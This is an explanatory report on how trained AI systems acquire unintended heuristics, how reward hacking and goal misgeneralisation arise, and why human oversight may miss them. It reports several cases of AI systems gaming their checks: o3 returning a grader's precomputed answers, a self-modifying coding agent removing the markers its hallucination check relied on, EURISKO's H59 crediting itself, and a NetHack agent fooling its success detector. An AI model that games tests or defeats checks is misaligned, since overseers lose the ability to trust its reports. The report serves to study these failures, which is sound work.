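# AI systems' own heuristics, the outcomes their designers did not intend, and the limits of human oversight

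## Background: trained systems, designers' intentions and human oversight

Designers of modern AI systems mostly choose a measure of success and use a training procedure to find behaviour that does well on it, rather than writing the system's rules themselves. Sometimes that behaviour is not what the designers wanted. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Whether oversight is enough depends partly on where the unwanted behaviour comes from.

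*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a simple case. The researchers had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

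No one had written a rule about lagoons. The rule came out of training.

### How training produces behaviour

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. In a network that processes images, the first layers might respond to edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into something like a face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, stresses that the network learns these features during training and that programmers do not code them by hand.

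Training repeats one short cycle an enormous number of times. The network produces an output, a formula measures how bad the output was, and an algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made it less bad. If L is the error, w is one weight and η is a small step size, the basic form of the change is:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The last term measures how much the error grows when w grows a little. Suppose a language model has to continue the phrase "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 20 per cent. A common error measure is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. A small adjustment might raise the probability to 21 per cent and lower the error to about 1.56, and the procedure then moves on to another example. Developers run this first stage, called pre-training, on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months.

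A later stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error instead of copying right answers. It receives a reward or a penalty for what it tries, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high reward more likely next time. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of people who judge the answers. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. The boat program also learned by reinforcement, with the game's points as its reward.

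This procedure uses the score but not the reason for it, so it reinforces behaviour that scores well through some accident of the set-up as strongly as behaviour that scores well because it does the job. *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, part of a catalogue of AI failures from the American non-profit MITRE, gives the example of a program trained to spot skin cancer in photographs. Only the pictures of cancerous lesions contained rulers, and the program based its decision on the rulers. That rule was accurate on those photographs but would fail in a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler beside it.

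Many of the rules that training finds are good, and some suit the network better than anything a programmer would have thought of. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers looked inside one of the company's Claude models while it added 36 and 59. The model used a method nobody had designed, in which one path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit. Combined, the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrongly described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers acknowledged that their technique captures only a fraction of what the model computes and takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

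### Two senses of "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" has an older meaning in AI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, used it for a shortcut that makes a search manageable. A program looking for a proof or a chess move faces far more possibilities than it can check, so the programmer writes a rule, such as "look at captures first", that people can read and change. The rule can fail, but it saves enough time to be worth having.

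Game-playing machines were already moving away from this when the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described them. The simplest kind rated each possible move with a weighted sum, something like:

value = a × (pieces gained) + b × (mobility) + c × (command of the pieces)

In a simple game-playing machine, people chose the factors used to evaluate a move and set their weights, and the machine played the move with the highest value. A more advanced machine periodically reviewed the record of past games and switched to the weights that best matched the games it had won, though programmers still chose the factors. A modern neural network learns the factors as well as the weights.

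In this report, a learned heuristic is a rule of thumb that a system acquires because it worked in training, not because a designer wrote it. Such a rule may not suit other conditions. Wiener noticed that the checkers machines of his day were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Most of them used the same strategy throughout the game, and a weighting that suited a crowded board became less relevant once few pieces remained.

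### Intention, specification and learned behaviour

The boat race involves three things that people ordinarily lump together as the "goal" of an AI system. The intention is what the designers wanted, which was to finish the race. The specification is what they set down for the system to achieve, which was points. The learned behaviour is what the system does after training, which was circling in a lagoon. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have drawn much the same distinction between the designers' "wishes", the "blueprint" from which they build and the "behaviour" that results.

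Designers rarely specify their intention directly, because it is hard to measure. Instead, they use a measurable proxy, such as whether code passes tests rather than whether it is correct. People also use proxies because they often make learning easier, but a proxy can change which strategy is best. DeepMind (2020) found this in the boat case, where the bonus for hitting blocks along the track made going in circles the optimal behaviour under the program's specification.

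A system can score well on its specification without doing what the specification was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A system trained with a correct reward can still competently pursue the wrong aim in new conditions, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) sort most failures into these two kinds in *AI Alignment*, a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, but say the two can be difficult to tell apart.

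A system with more general knowledge than the boat program can still act against an intention, even one it can describe correctly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its code instead found and returned the correct answer that the grading program had already computed, and disabled a step on which the timing depended. When the testers asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, it consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

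The testers gave o3 no reward for its scores. They inferred that the habit came from training, where similar tricks had presumably been rewarded. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers some support for this. It compares four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The behaviour has also persisted in more capable models. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had evaluated in the same test set-up.

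### AI agents and human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, without a human directing each step. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software that gives it a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer, and that feeds the result of each action back to the model. The user states a goal in ordinary language. From then on the model plans, acts, reads what happened and plans again, and it may go around this loop many times before anyone looks at the result. (Researchers in reinforcement learning also use "agent" more loosely, for any program that acts to earn a reward, so they would call the boat program an agent too.)

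Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, understand, correct or stop an AI system. Examples include an engineer reading an agent's log and a bank employee who can overturn an automated loan refusal. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve or take part in its decisions as it makes them. Agents make all of this harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that because agents act autonomously, people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. It also cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong.

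### Wiener's warning

The worry is much older than the technology. Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, which developed from a lecture to American scientists the previous December, he disputed the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put in, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction. He thought the checkers programs refuted this. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

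His central argument was that people may understand a machine too late for their criticism to be of any use. He granted that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it. The power to stop the machine is not enough either, since people also have to know that they should. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but the patient gets no signal from them about the body's position, and so cannot stand up.

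The most down-to-earth of his examples is a bottle factory with a program for maximum production. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had half a year to stop it, and presumably the means, but did not have the information. This example is more useful today than the one about the car because it shows that slow processes can also escape supervision.

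Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He applied this to war, warning that a machine that learned from war games whose rules of victory did not match what its country wanted might win on points even if the country did not survive.

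In Wiener's account, a disaster happens only if the machine has the wrong purpose and people cannot intervene soon enough. Wiener wrote as though people put the purpose into the machine directly, but when a system is trained, its designers specify a score, and training determines what the system ends up pursuing.

### The argument in four premises

The modern version of the argument covers both failures. Its first two premises are about the purpose, and the other two are about people's ability to step in.

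1. Training produces learned heuristics that designers did not choose.
2. Some of these heuristics depart from what the designers intended.
3. Over long tasks and wide use, the departures add up.
4. Human overseers cannot reliably catch them in time.

The conclusion is that human oversight, as organisations now practise it, does not guarantee the outcomes that designers intend.

This claim denies only that there is a guarantee, so it could be true even if oversight worked well on most days. It also concerns present practice, and better methods could make it obsolete. Some of the premises need more evidence than others. A few clear cases would establish the second, but the third and fourth depend on how quickly departures accumulate and how many of them people miss. A critic could accept the first two premises and still hold that most departures stay small or cancel out, or that overseers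 catch the ones that matter.

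## Heuristics that AI systems find for themselves

More than forty years ago, a program called EURISKO was producing its own rules of thumb, or heuristics, in a form that people could read. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had written an earlier program that discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to the ones it had. It stopped finding new ones after a couple of hundred, because the heuristics Lenat had given it dealt with sets and it had moved on to arithmetic. Lenat therefore built EURISKO to change its heuristics as well as its concepts, as he explained in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983).

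EURISKO stored each concept, including each heuristic, as a record with labelled slots. One slot showed who or what had created the record. Another, called Worth, held a score from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with the record's usefulness. In one run, a heuristic called H12 had done well, and a rule about successful rules led EURISKO to make it more general by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version came up as possibly relevant much more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

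EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, left the program to fight simulated battles overnight, and reviewed the results each morning, discarding heuristics he thought invalid. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Some of the designs exploited gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit still left enough crew, at 100. Lenat admitted that little of this applied to real navies. He also gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win, so a person was at least selecting among these heuristics, even if he hadn't written them.

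H59 was one of the first heuristics written by Lenat's program Eurisko, and it quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat could not understand what was so good about it until he monitored it closely. He found that whenever a new conjecture received a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the scoring system raised its Worth as a result. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that the heuristic had in effect learned to cheat, but the rule contained no notion of cheating. Preventing this kind of trick was difficult because the program's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small block of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

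(Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. EURISKO happened to eliminate that one early on, which solved the problem.)

### What separates a heuristic from its neighbours

H59 was a learned heuristic, but it "worked" only in that it scored well. In an earlier paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat pointed out that a heuristic is only as good as the judgement that a new situation resembles the old one, and that it can go out of date as the world changes. Stock prices, for example, may move too fast for a rule about them to be worth relying on.

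A bug is a mistake in the code, whereas a learned heuristic can come from training code that has no mistakes in it. But a heuristic can also depend on a bug. EURISKO found that a standard equality test in Lisp, its programming language, ran faster with a simpler test in front of it, which surprised Lenat. The rule was a real heuristic, since it saved time, but the gain turned out to come from a bug in that version of Lisp, which programmers immediately fixed.

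A bias is a consistent lean in the results, while a heuristic is a way of producing them. Whether a heuristic causes a bias depends on where people use it. The skin-cancer program's ruler rule, for instance, would lean heavily towards "cancer" only in a clinic that measured every mole. (Machine-learning researchers also talk about "inductive bias", meaning the kind of pattern a learning system tends to settle on when the data leave several possibilities open.)

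Heuristics are harder to distinguish from goals. A system with a goal pursues an outcome by any available route, while a heuristic only links a situation to a response. H59 made one fixed edit and could not find another route if someone blocked that one, even though it looked like a pursuit of status. EURISKO as a whole, however, continually generated new rules and kept those with high Worth, so it could have produced a replacement for H59. Selection can therefore produce something that behaves like a goal even if no single rule contains one.

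An algorithm in the strict sense, such as column addition, gives the right answer for every input it covers, while a heuristic only has to be right often enough. Heuristics can still combine to form an algorithm. Suppose one rule narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, another gives its last digit, and neither ever makes a mistake. Together they always give the exact answer. Language models do arithmetic in something like this way, but their rules sometimes make mistakes.

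### Judging sentences by their words

Lenat could read EURISKO's rules directly, but a neural network's rules lie in its weights, so researchers have to infer them from the network's behaviour or internal activity. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used behaviour to study natural language inference, a task in which a system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it.

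The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A system might get this right by understanding the grammar, or only by detecting that the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. If the judge and the actor swap places in the premise, the hypothesis no longer follows, but a system that relies on shared words will still accept it.

The researchers suspected three such shortcuts, each a narrower version of the one before. They counted how many examples in MNLI, a standard training set, supported each shortcut and how many contradicted it.

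| Heuristic | Accepts any hypothesis that is | Examples for | Examples against | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | built from the premise's words | 2,158 | 261 | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in the premise | 1,274 | 72 | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" |
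| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" |

A model that always followed the overlap rule would be right on 89 per cent of the examples the rule covers. It may not have learned much from the 261 exceptions either. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with one more shortcut about the word "not".

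To find out which rule models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, for 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that went together plausibly, so that a model couldn't succeed just by rejecting absurd sentences. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training set in each relevant construction.

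"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best available. All four scored well on the ordinary MNLI test, but on HANS they nearly always answered that the hypothesis followed from the premise. They were therefore almost perfect on the half of HANS where it did follow. On the other half they mostly scored below 10 per cent, where guessing would have given 50. BERT did somewhat better on a few constructions in that half. It was right 39 per cent of the time on pairs like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", but it scored zero when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

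One of the four models received no information about word order, so it could hardly have done better. That doesn't explain BERT's failures, since other research had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the training data, and adding examples like those in HANS reduced it. The models could learn a better rule, but they had little need of one to fit the original data. Nobody chose the rule they did learn, and behaviour alone can't prove that a model literally checks for overlapping words. BERT's uneven scores suggest something less consistent than one simple rule.

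### How a language model subtracts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside language models to find out whether they do arithmetic by a general method, like the one children learn at school, or have memorised the answers. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights, and used 226 − 68 as their running example.

The researchers first had to find the parts of the model that mattered. They ran the model on this sum, then ran it again with one component's activity replaced by the activity recorded during a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If the swap made the right answer much less likely, that component was important. This technique, called activation patching, identified a set of components that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on sums it could do. The researchers then applied the technique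 to single neurons, the small units inside each layer. For each arithmetic operation, about 200 neurons in each of sixteen later layers were enough, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the neurons in those layers.

Next, the researchers gave the model pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 and plotted which pairs activated each neuron. Many plots showed patterns a person could name. Some neurons responded when the answer fell in a certain range, some when a number left a particular remainder after division, and others when the digits fitted a template, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units. The researchers matched a neuron to a rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the sums that activated the neuron most. By that standard, 91 per cent of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

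The running example goes roughly like this:

1. The model takes in four pieces of text: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single piece, so it never receives the digits separately.
2. Neurons in the first layer add information about each number. One is active for numbers above 100, which covers 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, which covers 68.
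3. A few components called attention heads copy this information to the position of the equals sign, where the model will produce its answer.
4. In the later layers, heuristic neurons respond to the combination. One of them is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of the numbers in that range.
5. Other neurons raise the scores of other groups of numbers. The number with the highest total, 158, becomes the answer.

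Such rough rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose, for example, there were only three, and each gave one point to every number it allowed.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the neuron for the last rule failed to respond to this sum, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. The real model has thousands of these neurons, with unequal strengths, so it can usually still answer correctly when a few fail.

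Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 per cent from a starting point of 95 per cent, and the remaining rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy on other sums generally fell less. Disabling neurons from all the rules that covered a given sum reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number from unrelated rules. They repeated the test on Pythia-6.9B, using training snapshots that its developers had published. In every snapshot they examined, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the heuristics had not replaced an earlier, better method.

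The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so a lack of rules does not explain its errors. For the sums it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This is a rather weak explanation, and nobody could use it to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

The two paths that Anthropic traced in a Claude model, one for a sum's rough size and one for its last digit, fit this pattern. One worked example isn't enough to tell whether they count as a heuristic or an algorithm, because that depends on how reliable both are across other sums. Claude's own explanation doesn't help either, because Claude described the schoolbook algorithm instead of these two paths.

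### Predicting orbits without gravity

A rule that gives the right answers on one task may be the wrong rule for the next. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It learned to predict planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

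Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very well in the seventeenth century by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance r between two bodies:

F ∝ 1/r²

Newton's law, unlike Kepler's ellipses, also answers questions other than where a planet will be next. To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the network had organised its predictions around gravity, learning to predict the forces should have been easy. Its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got one that made no physical sense. A different slice of the data produced a different formula.

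They also developed a more general test, which works for any task where the true situation, or state, is known. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers repeatedly train the model on small invented datasets and look at how it fills in the missing answers. They then calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same board)

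distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different boards)

A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 1 on respecting state and 0 on distinguishing it, so a good model needs to score well on both. The Othello models tended to group positions by which next moves were legal, which is what they were trained to predict, rather than by the board itself. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a model can predict legal moves well without fully tracking the board.

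Vafa and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if they had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reproduced the orbit problem and argued that much of the failure came from how the network received its data. The original set-up had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code, so neighbouring positions started out no more alike than distant ones. Training on 20 billion tokens only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from the codes, they got a fit of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A network with such imprecise positions can't reliably measure the distances it needs to work out gravity.

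To fix this, the researchers gave the network plain coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not compound. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get it to learn Newtonian mechanics, they had to restrict it to the most recent points, because over a short enough time step a planet's next position depends only on its current position and the one just before. With this shorter history, the network developed an internal representation of force instead of continuing the curve.

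This is encouraging because designers can push a network towards a better rule with fairly simple changes, without writing the rule themselves. But Liu and colleagues knew they were looking for Newton's law and could check whether the network had found it. A company training a model to screen job applicants or write software has no equivalent law to check against.

### Exact methods and larger models

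Neural networks sometimes learn an exact method during training. The usual example is modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. Several studies cited by Nikankin and colleagues found that small networks built for this one task had learned a mathematical algorithm for it. It is unclear how far the result applies to general-purpose language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else.

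These studies refute the idea that neural networks can learn only heuristics. They weaken the first premise of the argument about oversight much less, because the designers of those networks didn't choose the algorithm either, and researchers had to analyze the networks' internals to discover it. A system can also use an exact method to compute the wrong thing.

The evidence on whether larger models outgrow heuristics is mixed. Older work shows some signs that they might: BERT, the most advanced model McCoy and colleagues tested, was the least misled by word overlap. However, Nikankin and colleagues found the same bag of heuristics in Llama3-70B, a model almost nine times the size of their main one. Liu and colleagues found that lengthening a network's internal codes beyond a fairly low point hardly improved its map of space. More data helped, with diminishing returns, while cutting the number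 of bins helped dramatically. In these cases, the form of the input data mattered more than the network's size. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that takes in numbers one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

All of these models are now small or old, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems, which may well pass HANS and subtract three-digit numbers without error. But a high score would not show how the systems get their answers, since the models that failed HANS also had high scores on the standard test at the time.

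### Would people recognise a non-human heuristic?

People also rely on heuristics and mostly manage. In a short forum post, *Biased AI heuistics* (the misspelling is in the title), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worried about a hypothetical, very capable AI that relied on huge numbers of heuristics unlike human ones. People understand human biases fairly well and can reason about an ideal agent that has none, but a machine with unfamiliar biases fits neither case. If an AI changed its mind too quickly, people would probably notice easily, but they would find it much harder if it did so only in some subjects and with some kinds of new information.

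One commenter replied that heuristics exist because they are easier to calculate than ideal answers, which might also make them easier for outsiders to predict. Another pointed out that humans function well with biases. But Armstrong worried that even if such an AI worked well, people would lose the ability to predict its decisions, and with it much of their ability to make sure it behaved.

The evidence so far is mixed. McCoy and colleagues guessed the overlap heuristic before they tested for it, perhaps because careless readers make a similar mistake. Most of the important neurons in Llama3-8B also matched rules with simple names, but the researchers had compiled their list of rules by looking for patterns that people can identify, which they acknowledged could distort the result. The remaining neurons had no clear pattern. The orbit model comes closest to what Armstrong feared, since its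 implied law of gravity was meaningless and changed with the data.

The commenter makes a fair point about simplicity, but a simple rule can also be hard to recognise. H59 did one thing, and people could read its code, but Lenat still had to watch it run before he understood why it scored so well.

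## How learned behaviour departs from what designers intended

Most of the learned heuristics described so far were odd but harmless. Llama3-8B, for example, subtracts by a method nobody at Meta chose, but it usually gives the answer its designers would want. The argument's second premise is the stronger claim that some learned heuristics depart from what the designers intended.

Learned behaviour can depart from what designers intended through reward hacking, in which the system exploits a flawed score, or through goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns the wrong goal even though the score is sound. It can also do so when several rules fit the training data equally well and the system learns one of them by chance, with the difference appearing only in use. These failures need different remedies, and a system can surprise its designers without any of them having occurred.

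### Unintended and unwanted behaviour

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them. Researchers recounted 16 for the first time, and the rest came from public accounts. One of the best-known is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, though Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have since studied its ideas and improved their own play.

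Move 37 was unintended only in the sense that nobody at DeepMind had planned it. The researchers wanted a program that won at Go, whose rules define winning exactly, and the move served that goal even though it was a surprise.

DeepMind researchers trained a controller for a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot plasma in place for fusion research. The Swiss physicists working with them had spent years refining their own controllers and were in awe when the new one kept the plasma stable for two seconds. However, it had used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy but asked the team not to use it again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

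Both behaviours scored well. They differed because nobody had included in the reward something any engineer at the tokamak knew, that the coils could break. A reasonable test of whether behaviour is unwanted is whether the designers would keep it once they understood it. Understanding it may take a while. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, recalled that for an hour or two after Move 37 he and his colleagues were unsure how the game would unfold.

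### Reward hacking

The boat that circled in a lagoon is the standard example of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A policy is a complete way of choosing actions, covering every situation the system might meet. Write J_true for how well a policy does, on average, at what the designers want, and J_proxy for how well it does on what they measure. The proxy is hackable if the system could change from some policy π to another policy π′ such that:

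J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a coding system and uses automated tests as a proxy for correct code.

| Share of tasks | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task and passes the tests | 60% | 50% |
| Passes the tests without solving the task | 0% | 30% |
| Total that pass the tests | 60% | 80% |

The tests are hackable because switching from system A to system B raises the test score, which is the proxy, from 60 to 80 but lowers the true score from 60 to 50. A company that selects by test results will pick B, the worse programmer.

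Checking some of the results by hand may not change this. If reviewers caught half of B's false passes, B would still score 65. They would have to catch more than two thirds for A to score higher. Reinforcement learning also repeatedly makes this comparison between slightly different policies, so a policy that games 31 per cent of the tasks has an advantage over one that games 30.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can adopt any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Outside these two cases, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. The proof shows only that such a change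 exists, not that training will find it. If the system is limited to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

Training does sometimes produce the bad change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Their system tests each new version and tends to build on the ones that score well. In one experiment, they wanted to fix a fault in the underlying language model, which sometimes falsely claimed to have run a software tool and invented the results. The researchers had the program insert special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked the tool use. A version could score up to 2 points for using its tools and not faking their use.

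Over 150 rounds, one version reached a score of 1.67 by getting the model to invent fewer results. Another reached a perfect 2.0, the best score of the run, after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the check was meant to detect, despite an instruction not to change them. The model still invented results, but the check could no longer detect them.

It isn't clear that the agent was trying to defeat the check. The researchers had hidden the checking code from it, and the notes in the new code describe the change as a more structured way to keep the log. But selection based only on scores would favour this version whether the edit was a trick or a clumsy tidy-up, much as EURISKO's scoring favoured H59. Zhang and colleagues did find that such cases were more frequent when the agent could see the checking code.

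More capable systems can find flaws that weaker ones missed. NetHack is a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, and one of its standard tests for AI is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that succeeded 40 per cent of the time, which amazed the researchers who trained it, because earlier methods had often failed altogether. They then found that it stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle.

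Earlier systems had never found this exploit. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because a language model had helped define its rewards, which made it explore more effectively.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, offer a theoretical account of why better search can make things worse. In their model, members of a population choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions succeeds. If the first action succeeds with probability p, the population grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. When the share is f instead, the growth lost in each generation is:

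loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.7, but the agents evaluate themselves against a mistaken target of 0.5. They will settle at 0.5, where the formula gives a loss of about 0.08, or roughly 8 per cent less growth per generation than at 0.7. Lo and Zhao proved that if agents generate and test more variants of themselves, they only reach the wrong target sooner. Their measured performance improves along the way. Real outcomes can eventually correct the population, because agents closer to 0.7 leave more descendants, but this may be slow. The model is very simple, and its mistaken target never changes, whereas real developers can change theirs if they notice the mistake.

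### Goal misgeneralisation

A correct reward doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The designers rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. In every training level, the coin was at the far right.

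The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward every time, so the reward could not have taught the agent to prefer one to the other. It learned to go right, which was presumably easier.

Unlike the boat in the lagoon, the CoinRun agent gave up reward when it ran past the coin. The score was already right, so improving it would not have helped. But the agent missed the coin much less often after the researchers moved it in even a small share of the training levels.

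The same researchers built a game in which an agent opens chests for reward and needs a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Its behaviour suggests that it had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

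"Goal" may be too strong a word, since the CoinRun agent might have had only a collection of responses that usually moved it to the right. The distinction makes little difference to the designers, because either way the agent remained competent and used its competence for something they didn't want. The failure would have been easier to notice if the agent had fallen into a pit on unfamiliar levels.

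### Underspecification

Sometimes the data leave the choice of rule so open that two copies of a system, trained in the same way, turn out differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They introduce it with the problem of predicting an epidemic from its first weeks. Early on, the number of infected people grows roughly as:

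I(t) ≈ I(0) × e^((β − γ)t)

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which people recover. Only the difference between the two can be estimated from the early data. Suppose it is 0.2 per day (these numbers are also invented). If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, the standard epidemic model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak. If β is 0.6 and γ is 0.4, the early curve looks the same, but the predicted peak is only about 6 per cent. Even a perfect fit to more data from the first weeks would not show which forecast was right.

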